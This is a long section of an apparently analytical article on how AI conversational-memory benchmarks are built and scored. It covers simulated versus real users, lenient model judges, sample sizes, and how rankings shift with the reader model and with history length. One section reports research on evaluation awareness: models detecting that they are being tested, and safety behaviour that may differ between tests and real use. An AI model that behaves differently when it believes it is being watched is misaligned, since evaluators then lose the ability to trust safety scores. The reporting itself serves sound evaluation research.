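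The table gives CogCanvas's scores on questions that link several planted facts, and on two benchmarks by other people. The two competing systems store passages of the conversation word for word. One uses the same search and ranking steps as CogCanvas, and the other uses a simpler search.

| Test | CogCanvas notes | Passages, same pipeline | Passages, simple search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted facts, linked questions | 81.0% | 25.0% | 55.5% |
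| LoCoMo, 699 questions | 28.0% | 43.9% | 27.6% |
| LongMemEval-S, 500 questions | 45.4% | 67.4% | 64.2% |

The notes beat the simple search by 25.5 points on the planted facts, tied with it on LoCoMo and lost to it by 18.8 points on LongMemEval-S. The runs on planted facts were months apart, but repeating the simple search changed its score by only 3 points, far too little to explain the reversal.

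Notes do badly on the public benchmarks because the extracting model has to select what to record before it is given the question. Planted facts are easy to select, since each is a single clear statement that fits one type of note, whereas people in LoCoMo mention things in passing. An examination covered 58 questions that were answered correctly from the passages but incorrectly from the notes, and whose answers each appear in a single turn. For 17 of them, the answer was in none of the notes. For another 23, it appeared only in raw text stored alongside a note, and the model had never recorded it as a fact. One such answer was that Caroline is single.

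The choice of judge does not explain the reversal. With seven judges from five companies, the passages beat the notes on LoCoMo by 13 to 17 points. The lead grew to 21 points when Claude models replaced OpenAI's in writing the notes and answering the questions.

The choice of comparison methods matters too. In an earlier version of the paper, CogCanvas also led on LoCoMo, scoring 34.7% against 25.6% for a simple passage search. The later version added a method that applied CogCanvas's search and ranking steps to passages, and it outscored CogCanvas. That version describes the planted-fact test as the best case for extracting notes.

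A test like this can still show whether a system does what its designer intended, and CogCanvas does when a user states a fact once and clearly. But it is a poor basis for comparing the system with others. When a paper introduces both a memory system and a benchmark, readers can compare the kinds of fact the benchmark tests with those the system stores. CogCanvas is designed to store all four kinds of fact planted in its benchmark.

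## How generated conversations differ from real ones

Two annotators gave BEAM's conversations an average of 4.57 out of 5 for realism. But researchers who give simulated users and real people the same tasks find large differences in how they write, how much they reveal and how they react when something goes wrong. Both findings can be true because an annotator who reads one conversation at a time can only judge whether a person might have written it, and a generated conversation can easily pass that test.

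### Rating one conversation at a time

Tavakoli and colleagues had two annotators with computer science backgrounds judge whether the user's messages sounded authentic, whether topics developed realistically and whether the scenario was believable. The two agreed well on a trial set of 20 conversations (kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.74), but the protocol included no real conversations for comparison. They rated the ten-million-token conversations the most realistic, at 4.8, although they read the smallest share of those.

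Liu, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* that rating simulated users one at a time can miss how alike they are, so they compare whole collections of dialogues instead. Suppose three in ten real users write in fragments such as "lease date??". One simulated user who writes complete sentences is then believable, but ten who all do so are suspicious, since ten real users would do that only 3% of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). An annotator who rates the ten separately is unlikely to notice. The objection applies to BEAM, because its prompt calls for informal writing from all 100 users and they probably write informally in much the same way.

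### Customer service with people and with simulators

The largest direct comparison uses τ-bench, a test of AI customer-service agents for an airline and a shop, in which a language model normally plays the customer. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced that model with 451 people. Three separate groups worked through the same 165 tasks, and 31 user simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

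Zhou and colleagues combine the results in an index from 0 to 100. For each behaviour, such as the share of messages that are polite, they compare the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its messages and people in 15.3% of theirs, so GPT-4o scores 48 on politeness. The index has six parts. Four are averages of behavioural scores like this one, and the other two cover the agent's success rate and the ratings the customer gives the agent afterwards. The human column shows how closely the groups of people match one another. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the best simulator.

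| Part of the index | What it covers | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | Politeness, message length and similar habits | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information | How much the customer reveals per message | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt and certainty, requests for information | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, blame, changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
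| Task outcomes | The agent's success rate at five levels of difficulty | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings | The customer's survey answers about the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| Whole index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The best simulator is 16.7 points away from people, and communication style accounts for about 7 of those points. Ratings matter little for a memory benchmark, because the simulated user does not grade anyone, but leaving them out only narrows the gap to 15.4.

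The index may still make simulators look more human than they are, because it compares average rates. If 15% of people were always polite and the rest never were, a simulator whose customers were each polite 15% of the time would get a perfect score for politeness.

Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers often gave their name, email address, order number and date in one message, where a person would write that they need help with a return under "Sarah". People sometimes told the agent that its rules were ridiculous, while simulators tended to suggest trying something else. The evidence for this difference in reactions is weaker, because the count covers every message and not just those that follow a mistake.

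Simulated customers like these are easier to serve. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and more with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. It completed fewer with four models trained specifically to imitate people, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to those models' difficulty in following the task instructions. τ-bench's automatic check for success is doubtful, since participants said that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded. But the check was the same for people and simulators, so it does not explain the gap.

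The human conversations used for comparison have limits too. The participants were paid to play customers with written goals, and someone who had really missed a flight might be ruder or give up sooner. The participants were also mostly English speakers in the United States.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix the simulator, GPT-5 mini, by rewriting its prompt to include instructions based on what they had learned about people. On 50 tasks, some features moved closer to the human rates, but the index fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

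### Ordinary chats and searches

Liu and colleagues' framework, RealSim, covers the more common case of someone chatting with an assistant. It includes about 1,000 real dialogues from two public collections, in 16 areas such as nutrition, travel and job applications. A model summarized each user's goal, and seven simulators then pursued the same goals in conversation with GPT-4o mini. Three simulators had a generic instruction to act as a human user, and three had a persona written for the task, such as an adult who has just learned that they have diabetes. The seventh was UserLM, which Naous and colleagues had trained on real users' messages.

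The comparison covers eight dimensions. In the last two columns, a score of 0 would mean that simulated users gave feedback or disclosed personal details in the same pattern as real users.

| User | Words per conversation | Gap in feedback | Gap in personal disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 150 | – | – |
| UserLM | 90 | 6.7 | 22.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, generic | 418 | 45.4 | 49.6 |
| GPT-4o mini, persona | 524 | 45.3 | 77.7 |
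| Gemma 3, generic | 309 | 27.6 | 57.9 |
| Gemma 3, persona | 412 | 25.4 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.2, generic | 659 | 27.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.2, persona | 2,102 | 27.3 | 91.5 |

Simulated users told the assistant more about their relationships, their past and their plans than real people do, and giving them personas widened the gap with all three models. This matters for memory tests such as LoCoMo and BEAM, which give their simulated users detailed profiles. A simulated user tends to recite its profile, so the history may contain far more personal facts than a real one of the same length.

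Simulated users gave much more positive feedback than real users. Newer models' messages are closer to real ones in some surface features. A grammar checker found errors in GPT-5.2's generic messages at about the same rate as in real ones (9.9 against 9.2), but found far fewer in messages from GPT-4o mini and Gemma 3.

UserLM came closest to real users on most of these measures, but it scored only 62.0 on Zhou and colleagues' index, below most of the prompted models they list. It was trained on one of the two collections that RealSim draws on, which helped it there. A customer-service task also requires a simulator to follow detailed instructions, which this small model does badly. A simulator may therefore be realistic in one setting but not in another.

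*AutoSim* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) compared simulated searchers with real people looking for information through conversation. The simulated searchers wrote 37.5 words per message on average, while the real ones wrote 12.8. A classifier trained to tell the two apart had an AUC of 0.88, meaning that, given one message of each kind, it ranked the simulated one as more artificial 88% of the time. Guessing gives 50%.

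Shortening the messages was easy, but it did not make them pass as real. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried a one-line instruction to be brief, an automatic search for better prompts, and a prompt with examples of real messages. The examples cut the average length to 12.3 words, but the classifier still distinguished the generated messages from real ones with an AUC of 0.94. No prompt got the AUC below about 0.85. When they instead continued a small model's training on real searchers' messages (fine-tuning), the AUC fell to 0.45.

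The paper concludes that neither the classifier nor a human reader can tell the fine-tuned simulator from a person. Three people read whole dialogues and identified the original simulator in 28 to 30 of 30 trials, but the fine-tuned one in only 4 to 11. The score of 4 conflicts with that conclusion, because a reader who was guessing would get four or fewer right only about three times in 100,000. That reader could tell the two apart but mistook the simulator for the person.

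The style of the messages changed what the searches found. On one collection of 116 turns, the real searchers' queries returned nothing relevant 86% of the time. On those same turns, the original simulator's queries found a relevant passage 57% of the time and the fine-tuned simulator's 14%. A test with the original simulator would have hidden most of the search system's failures. Length was not the main reason, since a simulator told to be terse still made the system look better than it was. On a second, easier collection of 41 turns, no simulator had a detectable effect. The "real" messages in both collections came from the organizers of a research competition, who may write more carefully than the public.

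### When simulators agree with people

In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) give the best opposing evidence. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with nine AI assistants on mathematics problems or on documents such as emails and blog posts. These people then rated the assistants. Simulated users also talked with the same assistants, and GPT-4o rated those conversations.

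With a simple prompt, the simulators' ratings correlated with people's ratings at 0.61 in mathematics and 0.55 in writing. Adding a profile of the user raised these correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulators still wrote longer messages than people did, averaging 23.5 words against 15.5 in mathematics and 58.2 against 32.6 in writing. A simulated user can evidently show which assistants are better without writing exactly like a person.

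The agreement depended on conditions that memory benchmarks rarely meet. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the real user's own conversation, so it described how that person wrote, gave feedback and asked for clarification. A benchmark about invented people has no such conversation to use. BEAM, for example, has a model blend six randomly chosen Myers–Briggs personality types into each user.

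The correlations are also computed from averages for 27 groups, each pairing one assistant with one difficulty level or document type. The assistants ranged from GPT-4o to the much weaker Phi-3 models. In the writing task, people rated all the assistants except the two Phi-3 models about equally, so much of the correlation there may come from distinguishing those two from the rest. The top memory systems on LongMemEval differ by less than one percentage point, so a simulator that can pick out a bad assistant may be no use for separating them. Dou and colleagues also studied only single sessions.

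In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested whether training an assistant with simulated users makes it better at helping real ones. They trained copies of one small assistant by rewarding good conversations with a simulator, varying only the simulator between copies, and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained with a role-playing model won 51% of comparisons against the untrained assistant, no better than chance. The copy trained with a simulator fine-tuned on real chats won 58%.

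On a separate test built from real users' requests, the fine-tuned simulator's advantage was largest for creative writing and role play and not significant for mathematics and coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that tasks with a correct answer depend more on the assistant's ability than on its interaction with the user. Memory questions such as "When does my lease start?" also have correct answers, so an unrealistic user might affect them less than it would affect open-ended advice. But they depend on the user in a way that mathematics problems do not, because the user's messages are what the system has to remember.

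### Conversations that lasted months

A few benchmarks avoid the problem by using real conversations. *MemUse* (Sumida, Inoue and Kawahara, 2026) covers the longest period. For this benchmark, 40 people kept a diary by chatting with an AI companion called Luke from November 2025 to February 2026. *MemUse* compares its dataset with earlier benchmarks, including LUFY, a dataset from the same group that covers about nine days, and REALTALK, which covers three weeks. The last column gives the number of test items as a share of the user's turns.

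| Benchmark | Conversations | Sessions per user | User turns per user | Test items per 100 user turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoCoMo | Generated | 27.2 | 294.1 | 24.0 |
| LongMemEval | Mostly generated | 47.7 | 244.8 | 0.4 |
| LUFY | Real | 4 | 123.1 | 23.8 |
| REALTALK | Real | 21.9 | 193.7 | 14.6 |
| MemUse | Real | 46.8 | 269.9 | 1.4 |

In MemUse, four months of diary chats came to about 270 messages per person. At that rate, a participant would take about 13 years to write the 10,435 user messages in a ten-million-token BEAM conversation. Participants had to chat for only an hour a month, so a programmer who uses an assistant all day would reach that number much sooner. Still, most real histories are probably closer in size to LoCoMo's conversations than to BEAM's longest.

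Sumida and colleagues searched the diaries for moments when memory visibly mattered and found 147, or 1.4% of user turns. Luke brought up the past in 66 of these, and users repeated something they had said before in 62. Users asked directly whether Luke remembered something in only 11, or about one per thousand user turns, yet most benchmarks test memory with direct questions. The search caught only explicit signals, so it missed every case in which Luke should have remembered something and the user did not remark on it.

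Sumida and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 mini in two ways on the 72 moments that users initiated, each time with all earlier turns in its prompt. The model correctly answered 78.8% of factual questions about the earlier conversation, but when replying to the user's message, it mentioned 7.9% of those facts. In one case, a user planned to relax with the music Luke had recommended, and the model wished them calm and comfort without naming any of it.

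The 71-point gap exaggerates the failure, since a friendly reply does not need to list every fact. The researchers' ideal reply to the music message names just one of the recommended artists. A more lenient measure counts any reply that shows memory of the topic. By that measure, the model succeeded 22.2% of the time, and GPT-5.5 reached 53.4% with only a summary of past conversations.

The participants did not seem to notice better recall. Luke's memory setup varied at random from session to session, and accuracy on existing benchmarks ranged from 19.7% to 70.1% across the seven setups, but average satisfaction barely changed. Every setup included a summary of earlier conversations, so the result shows only that more memory made little difference to these users. In the 48 relevant sessions, satisfaction was somewhat higher when the reply showed memory of the topic, but those sessions came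 from just 16 people.

Factual questions about real conversations are not obviously harder than those about generated ones. GPT-4.1 mini averaged 70.1% across LoCoMo, LUFY and REALTALK, and 78.8% on MemUse's questions. These figures don't isolate the effect of using real conversations, because the 70.1% average mixes generated and real histories and the questions differ. None of these studies tests the same memory systems on matched questions about a generated history and a real one.

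### What this means for long histories

The simulator studies cover short conversations. RealSim stopped every simulation after ten turns, and the customer-service and tutoring conversations each had a single goal. Any conclusion about a history of several months is therefore an inference from these studies.

Generated users probably state facts too clearly. In turn 240, a real person in Mara's place might write "ugh he's pushed it back two weeks". That message doesn't contain the word "lease" or a date, so a system has to work out who "he" is, find the original date in turn 12 and add 14 days. A generated Mara is more likely to write that her landlord has moved the start of her lease to 15 May, which a simple search would find. In REALTALK, the evidence turns often share no content words with the question. Zerhoudi and colleagues' results suggest that generated wording makes searches look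 more successful than they would be with real users.

Simulated users probably also correct the assistant too rarely. Real customers push back more than simulated ones, and because BEAM's user messages are written in advance, its simulated users have little chance to do so. If the assistant gets Mara's date wrong and she does not object, the history contains two dates and nothing to show which is right.

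The idea that generated conversations wander less than real ones has the least support. Plans and assigned topics keep generated sessions on topic, but none of these studies measured how far real ones stray. Liu and colleagues could not have measured this, because they selected dialogues about a single task and removed irrelevant turns.

Some differences can make the test harder. Wordy simulated users make a history longer, and talkative ones fill it with personal facts that a system could confuse with the evidence. Real users also repeat themselves, as the diary study found, which gives a memory system more chances to store a fact, whereas BEAM's prompt for user messages allows each detail in a batch only once. It is reasonable to suspect that scores on generated histories are too high, but the size of the error is unknown, and some systems' scores could be too low.

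A benchmark builder could measure how generated conversations affect results by giving the same plan to a model and to people, asking the same questions about both histories, and checking whether the scores and the ranking of systems stay the same. Zhou and colleagues recommend a similar approach for agents, using simulators for broad comparisons and people for a smaller set of tasks. Dou and colleagues' human conversations cost about 70 to 95 cents per exchange. At that rate, a 240-turn history (120 exchanges) would cost around $80 to $115, and 50 of them less than $6,000. Participants would have to spread the sessions over weeks, and paying them more would not shorten that time.

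### Models that recognize a test

An unrealistic conversation can also change how the tested model behaves, if the model realizes it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them up to five yes-or-no questions about which kind each transcript was. The AUC for telling the two kinds apart ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each company's family, the newest model did best, so models released since then may well do better.

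These figures do not isolate the effect of generated text, because many of the test transcripts were short exam-style questions, which a model can recognize as tests from the task alone. In a more relevant result on writing style, *EvalDetectBench* had six models judge real coding sessions in which the assistant was one of the same six. Every judge considered the sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the most like real use, and the identity of the assistant explained about 11% of the variation in the judgements. The effect remained when another model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. The model that writes the assistant's side of a generated history may therefore affect how much the history looks like a test, even if the user's side is convincing.

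Models can also detect the difference without being asked. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that in all six models it studied, a simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from prompts of real use, with an AUC above 0.7. This does not mean the models act on the difference. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, therefore measures both whether a model can identify a test when asked and whether it mentions being tested unprompted.

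In a safety evaluation, a model may behave well because it infers that it is being tested, or badly because it treats a simulation as having no consequences. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% during training. They also cite experiments in which altering the internal signals linked to this awareness changed the models' safety-related behaviour. A safety score from a simulated conversation may therefore not predict how the model behaves with real users.

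Recall questions are less affected by this, because the correct start date for Mara's lease is 15 May whether or not the model detects a test. A benchmark such as *BeliefShift*, which tests how an assistant treats a user whose opinions change, is more affected. An assistant that recognizes the user as simulated might hold to the facts more firmly than it would with a real person, whom it might try to please.

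The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* points out that a model's suspicion that it is being tested is sometimes harmless. If a task looks like a test but also occurs in real use, the model will be just as suspicious there, so the test still represents its normal behaviour. This argument applies to the subject of a conversation but not to the way a simulated user writes. A simulated user can make the model suspicious by being unfailingly polite and giving every detail at once, which real users rarely do.

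## How much a score on such a benchmark can show

Even if a builder gets the conversations, the questions and the answer key right, the published score still depends on which model writes the answers (the reader), which judge marks them, how many questions there are, and what the tester compares the system with. Any of these can move a score by more than the gap between the leading systems.

### How lenient the judge is

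Many LoCoMo scores come from a judge with a lenient prompt. The version in *Cognis* (2026), adapted from Mem0's, instructs the judge to be generous and to accept a reply "as long as it touches on the same topic" as the reference answer. In the prompt's example, the reference answer is a shell necklace bought in Hawaii. Taken literally, the rule would also accept "some kind of souvenir".

penfieldlabs tested this by generating a wrong answer to each of LoCoMo's 1,540 answerable questions. Each answer stayed on the right topic but missed every specific detail. The judge, gpt-4o-mini with the prompts from published evaluations, accepted 62.81% of them. It did much better when an answer gave a wrong name or date, catching about 89% of those.

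Model judges look reliable in other tests. *EvalMem* (2026), a method for finding out why memory systems fail, had people mark 120 answers drawn at random from real test runs. The judge, gpt-5-mini, agreed with them on 96.7%. *Fidelity Before Structure* (2026) checked gpt-4o-mini, the model that penfieldlabs tested, on 100 questions. The model agreed with one of the paper's authors on 95% and with an independent annotator on 89%, while the two people agreed with each other on 90%.

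Both findings can be true because vague wrong answers are probably uncommon in ordinary test runs. Suppose that out of 100 answers, 75 are right, 22 give a wrong detail and 3 are wrong but vague. If the judge accepts all the right answers, 11% of the wrong details and 63% of the vague ones, it makes about four mistakes and agrees with people 96% of the time.

The leniency toward vague wrong answers matters when one system gives them more often than another. Suppose two systems each answer 70% of the questions correctly. The first scores about 73% if all its wrong answers contain wrong details, while the second scores about 89% if all its wrong answers are vague. A memory system that finds the right session but not the detail in it will tend to give vague answers.

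penfieldlabs concludes that score differences smaller than the 63% acceptance rate can't be interpreted. That is too strong, because 63% is not a margin of error. The effect on a score depends on how many vague answers a system gives, which a tester can estimate by reading a sample of the answers that the judge accepted.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect standard, because people may be marking against a wrong reference answer. In the LoCoMo-Plus paper, Li and colleagues describe a reply that correctly gave Saturday where the reference answer had the wrong day. Two people marked the reply wrong because they followed the reference, so when the judge marked it right based on the dialogue, this counted as a disagreement.

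### Marking the same answers twice

Chanhnourack had the same judge mark one set of 500 LongMemEval answers a second time. The judge changed two answers from correct to incorrect and one from incorrect to correct, so the score went from 479 to 478. The rival system Chronos also scored 478, so the second marking alone turned a one-answer lead into a tie.

Repeats on the same day can make a judge seem more consistent than it is. Chanhnourack had 144 saved answers marked three times in a row, and no mark changed between repeats. But all three repeats rejected an answer that the same judge, with the same prompt, had accepted about a month earlier.

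Many individual marks can change while the total barely moves. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) re-marked the same 516 answers with the same judge model and rubric, but accessed the model by a different route. The two sets of verdicts agreed 89.1% of the time. The verdict on whether an answer contained an invented claim changed for 16 answers, 11 in one direction and 5 in the other, so the share judged to contain one fell only from 13.0% to 12.0%.

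Changing the judge has larger effects. Chanhnourack compared answers by Claude Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol to the same questions. With GPT-4o as judge, Opus scored 479 and Sol 474. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge, Opus scored 469 and Sol 471. The reversal came entirely from the 30 questions that the models should have declined to answer, where GPT-4o accepted 27 of Opus's answers and Sonnet accepted 20.

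Spencer had DeepSeek V3.2 re-mark 8,985 answers that Claude Sonnet 5 had already marked, and the two judges agreed on 87.9%. DeepSeek rejected 1,029 answers that Sonnet had accepted and accepted only 54 that Sonnet had rejected, so most systems' scores fell by 8 to 12 points. A large lead can survive a change of judge. In *Cooperative Memory Paging with Keyword Bookmarks for Long-Horizon LLM Conversations* (2026), four judges marked answers to 100 LoCoMo questions, and all four ranked the same method first even though some were much stricter than others.

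### How many questions a benchmark needs

If a system's true accuracy is p and it answers n independent questions, its score will fall within about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) of p in 95% of tests. For 30 questions and p = 0.5, that is ±18 points. Pakhomov and colleagues use this margin to criticize LongMemEval, which has only 30 questions about preferences. The margin is widest at p = 0.5, and for a system with 90% accuracy it is about ±11 points. On all 500 questions, Chanhnourack's score of 479 has a 95% interval of 93.7% to 97.2%, almost the same as the interval for Chronos.

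A comparison is more precise when both systems answer the same questions, because the tester can ignore those on which both succeed or both fail. Edogun, Obigwe and Mehmood (2026), in *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory*, compared their own system, which stores short facts, with a plain search of the transcript. On LoCoMo's four answerable categories, only their system was right on 238 questions and only the search was right on 133. Their system's lead of 6.8 points is far more than chance would produce.

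The same paper shows that small samples can mislead. One proposed improvement scored 5.6 points higher on 108 questions but half a point lower on 214. The researchers calculate that a lead must be at least 9.4 points to be statistically significant with 108 questions, 5.5 with 322 and 2.2 with 1,985. Reliably detecting leads of these sizes would take more questions, because a true lead of exactly the minimum size would reach significance only about half the time.

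When Edogun and colleagues added the fifth category, questions that a system should decline to answer, their system's lead shrank to 2.0 points, which could be due to chance. But they describe these questions as having ordinary reference answers, such as "self-care is important", while LoCoMo's answer key is blank for nearly all of them. They probably took these references from a separate field in LoCoMo's file that stores tempting wrong answers. If so, they gave marks for those wrong answers, and the 2.0 points understate their system's lead.

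### Questions about the same conversation

The formula above assumes independent questions, but LoCoMo has about 200 questions on each of ten conversations. If a memory system stores one session badly, it may fail every question about that session. The design effect corrects for this. It is D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of questions per conversation and ρ is the correlation between results within a conversation. With m = 200 and ρ = 0.05, D = 1 + 199 × 0.05 = 10.95. The 2,000 questions are then equivalent to about 183 independent ones, and the largest margin of error grows from ±2.2 points to ±7.2.

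The value of 0.05 is an assumption, and Edogun and colleagues' results suggest that the real correlation is lower. Their system's accuracy ranged from 56.4% to 73.2% across the ten conversations, a spread of 17 points, and the search method's spread was 16. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 10 points if the questions were independent and about 35 if the correlation were 0.05. The observed spreads fit a correlation of roughly 0.01, which would make 2,000 questions about as informative as 670 independent ones. Ten conversations are too few for a precise estimate.

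Comparing two systems on the same conversations removes part of this problem, since a hard conversation lowers both scores. The gap between the systems can still vary, and in this study one system led on some conversations and the other led on others. A tester can allow for this by calculating the margin of error from whole conversations instead of single questions.

Adding conversations helps more than adding questions. BEAM also has 2,000 questions, but spreads them over 100 conversations. At a correlation of 0.05, they would be equivalent to about 1,030 independent questions, over five times as many as with LoCoMo's layout. LongMemEval avoids most of the problem by giving each question its own history.

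### Reading everything, or just searching

A memory system's score means little without the score of the same reader given the whole history. On ConvoMem, Pakhomov and colleagues found that this full-context baseline scored 70–82%, against 30–45% for the memory product Mem0, on histories of fewer than 150 conversations. The gap depends on the type of question:

| Question type | Full history in the prompt | Mem0 |
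|---|---|---|
| Facts the user stated, shortest histories | 94.7% | 77.5% |
| Preferences | 77–90% | 30–45% |
| Facts the user never refers back to | 63–82% | 25–45% |

The headline figures therefore apply to the harder types of question, and Mem0 does much better on simple facts. It was also up to 95 times cheaper per answer at 300 conversations.

Tanguturi argues that LongMemEval and BEAM cannot distinguish a memory system from a model whose prompt is long enough to hold the whole history. penfieldlabs makes the same point about LongMemEval-S, whose histories fit into most current models' prompts. However, whether a model given the whole history beats a memory system depends on how well that model handles long text.

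Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?*, compared the full-context baseline with a plain search. Their search cuts the raw transcript into short pieces, finds the 128 that best match the question and has a second model choose 15 of them for the reader. On LongMemEval, GPT-4.1 mini scored 65.6% with the full history and 87.5% with the search. On MEME, a benchmark of changing facts, the result depended on the reader:

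| Reader on MEME | Full history | Plain search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 29.3% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 63.2% | 43.2% |

A full-context score from one reader model does not show how another would do, so the full-context baseline has to use the same reader as the memory system it is compared with.

Plain search is also a strong baseline. It beat all the dedicated memory systems that Bao and colleagues compared in six of seven combinations of benchmark and reader. Its lead ranged from 0.13 to 5.53 points, and the smallest, on LongMemEval, amounts to less than one question. Plain search was also much faster to set up. Loading one conversation of nearly a million tokens took 20 minutes with plain search and 27 hours with the slowest memory system that finished.

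Plain search also scored 93.7% on LoCoMo. A perfect system would score about 93.6%, because some answers in the key are wrong. At this level, a higher LoCoMo score no longer shows that a system remembers more.

### The reader and the definition of a hit

Chanhnourack also gave eight readers the same selected passages from LongMemEval, and their scores ranged from 93 to 479 out of 500. The four strongest were within 14 answers of each other. Some readers had access to tools and others did not, so the range does not reflect the models alone. But without knowing which reader was used, one can infer almost nothing about the memory system from a score.

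If all systems use the same reader, their ranking may be more stable than their scores. In *EvalMem*, which compared seven memory systems, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 raised LoCoMo accuracy by 2.8 points on average and mainly swapped systems that were nearly tied. Changing the benchmark affected the ranking more. TiMem came first on LoCoMo and fifth on LongMemEval, while EverMemOS came third on LoCoMo and first on LongMemEval.

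Scores from different papers are harder to compare. With GPT-4o mini as the reader, EverMemOS scored 72.4% on LoCoMo in *EvalMem* and 86.8% in Bao and colleagues' table. *EvalMem* included the questions that a system should decline to answer, limited each system to ten retrieved records and replaced the model that EverMemOS uses for search. A third paper could cite either number as the LoCoMo score for EverMemOS without mentioning these differences.

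Some papers score the search step directly, which requires deciding what counts as finding the evidence. For example, a memory system may store both turn 240, in which Mara gives her new lease date, and a note made from that turn, "Mara's lease has been delayed". If the search returns only the note, the result comes from the right turn but lacks the date.

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Same Ranking, Different Winner*, scored the same saved search results under different rules. One rule gave credit only for the original turn, and another only for notes derived from it. Switching between these rules changed the score on 83.4% to 94.0% of the questions. On LoCoMo, the search model BGE-M3 ranked first of four under the first rule and last under the second, though the four were tested on slightly different sets of questions.

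Giving a search credit for any item derived from the right turn inflates its score. Panthi and Abdelfattah examined 1,902 cases in which a search missed the original turn but received credit for a derived note. A panel of five models judged that the note fully supported the answer in only 29.2% of these cases.

A score also depends on how much of the reply the tester grades. Chanhnourack's method beat a simpler one on LoCoMo by 2.02 points when he graded complete replies by word overlap, but it scored 0.04 points lower when he graded only the final answer line of the same replies.

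### Rankings that change with length

A ranking at one history length may not hold at another. Spencer tested several memory designs on the same six simulated users after three, six and nine weeks. One design keeps a summary of limited size, and a model removes old material when it fills up. Another stores facts in a graph, a network of linked entries that can grow without limit. A third combines the graph with a summary.

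| Design | Week 3 | Week 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of limited size | 81.2% | 78.4% |
| Graph without a limit | 75.9% | 90.4% |
| Combination | 80.2% | 93.2% |
| Whole history in the prompt | 82.4% | 88.9% |

The summary scored lower than the graph because it dropped old facts. Its accuracy on questions about the earliest weeks fell from 96.3% to 72.2%, while the graph's rose to 100%.

The change in favor of the graph appeared for five of the six users with the first judge and for all six with the second. With six users, even a unanimous result has a 1 in 32 probability of arising by chance under the two-sided test that Spencer used. Each percentage is based on 324 answers, but these come from 108 questions, each attempted three times.

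Spencer built the combined design and released it as a software library, Veracium, so he has an interest in the result. He designed it after an earlier version did badly on his shorter test, but he settled the design before generating the six long-history users. Whether the combined design beats reading everything depends on the judge. At nine weeks it scored 93.2% against 88.9% for reading everything with the first judge, but trailed by 260 correct answers to 272 with the second.

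The reversal probably depends less on the number of weeks than on the summary's size limit. Spencer's histories are short even at nine weeks, but the summary contained only about 1,200 tokens, less than a quarter of the full history. A larger summary would presumably have stayed ahead for longer. A benchmark with a single history length favors designs whose limits happen to suit that length, so testers should report results at several lengths, as BEAM does.

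### BEAM's contradiction scores

In the original tests of BEAM, no score on the contradiction questions was above 0.053. Tavakoli and colleagues took this as a sign that detecting contradictions is an open problem, but a rubric that no reasonable answer could satisfy would also produce scores near zero.

More recent results make a broken rubric unlikely. *MemStrata* (2026) reports scores on 30 contradiction questions from the million-token conversations, using BEAM's official judge prompt. Its memory system scored 0.788, and a plain search with the same reader scored 0.742. With 30 questions, that difference is well within the margin of error, but the rise from 0.05 is not. The developers had used other BEAM questions while building their system, but that can't explain the plain search's score.

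Since plain search did nearly as well as the memory system, better memory is probably not the main reason for the rise. The reader was newer, and its instructions may have encouraged it to look for conflicts. *MemStrata* also used a different judge, GPT-5.5, while the default in BEAM's code is GPT-4.1 mini, according to *Wontopos Tablet 2* (2026). Marking the original answers with the new judge, and the new answers with the old one, would show how much of the rise is due to the judge.

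The low early scores may also reflect how models behave more than what they remember. A model that recalls both of Mara's conflicting statements, picks the later one and answers "15 May" gets little credit, because the rubric rewards pointing out the conflict.

No audit of BEAM's contradiction rubric seems to exist, but *Bookkeeping, Composition, or Unreachable Gold?* (2026) shows how one might work. It examines the conflict questions in another benchmark, MemoryAgentBench, which presents a numbered list of facts, some of which overwrite earlier ones. A simple program keeps the latest version of each fact and looks up the answers. If the program's answer matches the key, the question requires only bookkeeping. If it doesn't, a person can check whether the question requires more than bookkeeping or the key is wrong. BEAM's contradictions are in ordinary conversation, so an auditor would have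 to start from the plan and check that both statements appear in the transcript and that nothing later resolves the contradiction.

BEAM's overall scores have risen as well. On a sample of 300 questions about the million-token conversations, *MemStrata* reports 0.738 for its system and 0.706 for plain search. The best average in the original tests at that length was 0.336. The overall score is sensitive to the scoring method. For questions about the order of events, BEAM uses a rank correlation between the order in the reply and the correct order. The developers of *Wontopos Tablet 2* at first used the ordinary rubric for these questions, which raised their overall score by about four points. Since event ordering is one of ten question types, the score for that type must have been inflated by about 40 points.

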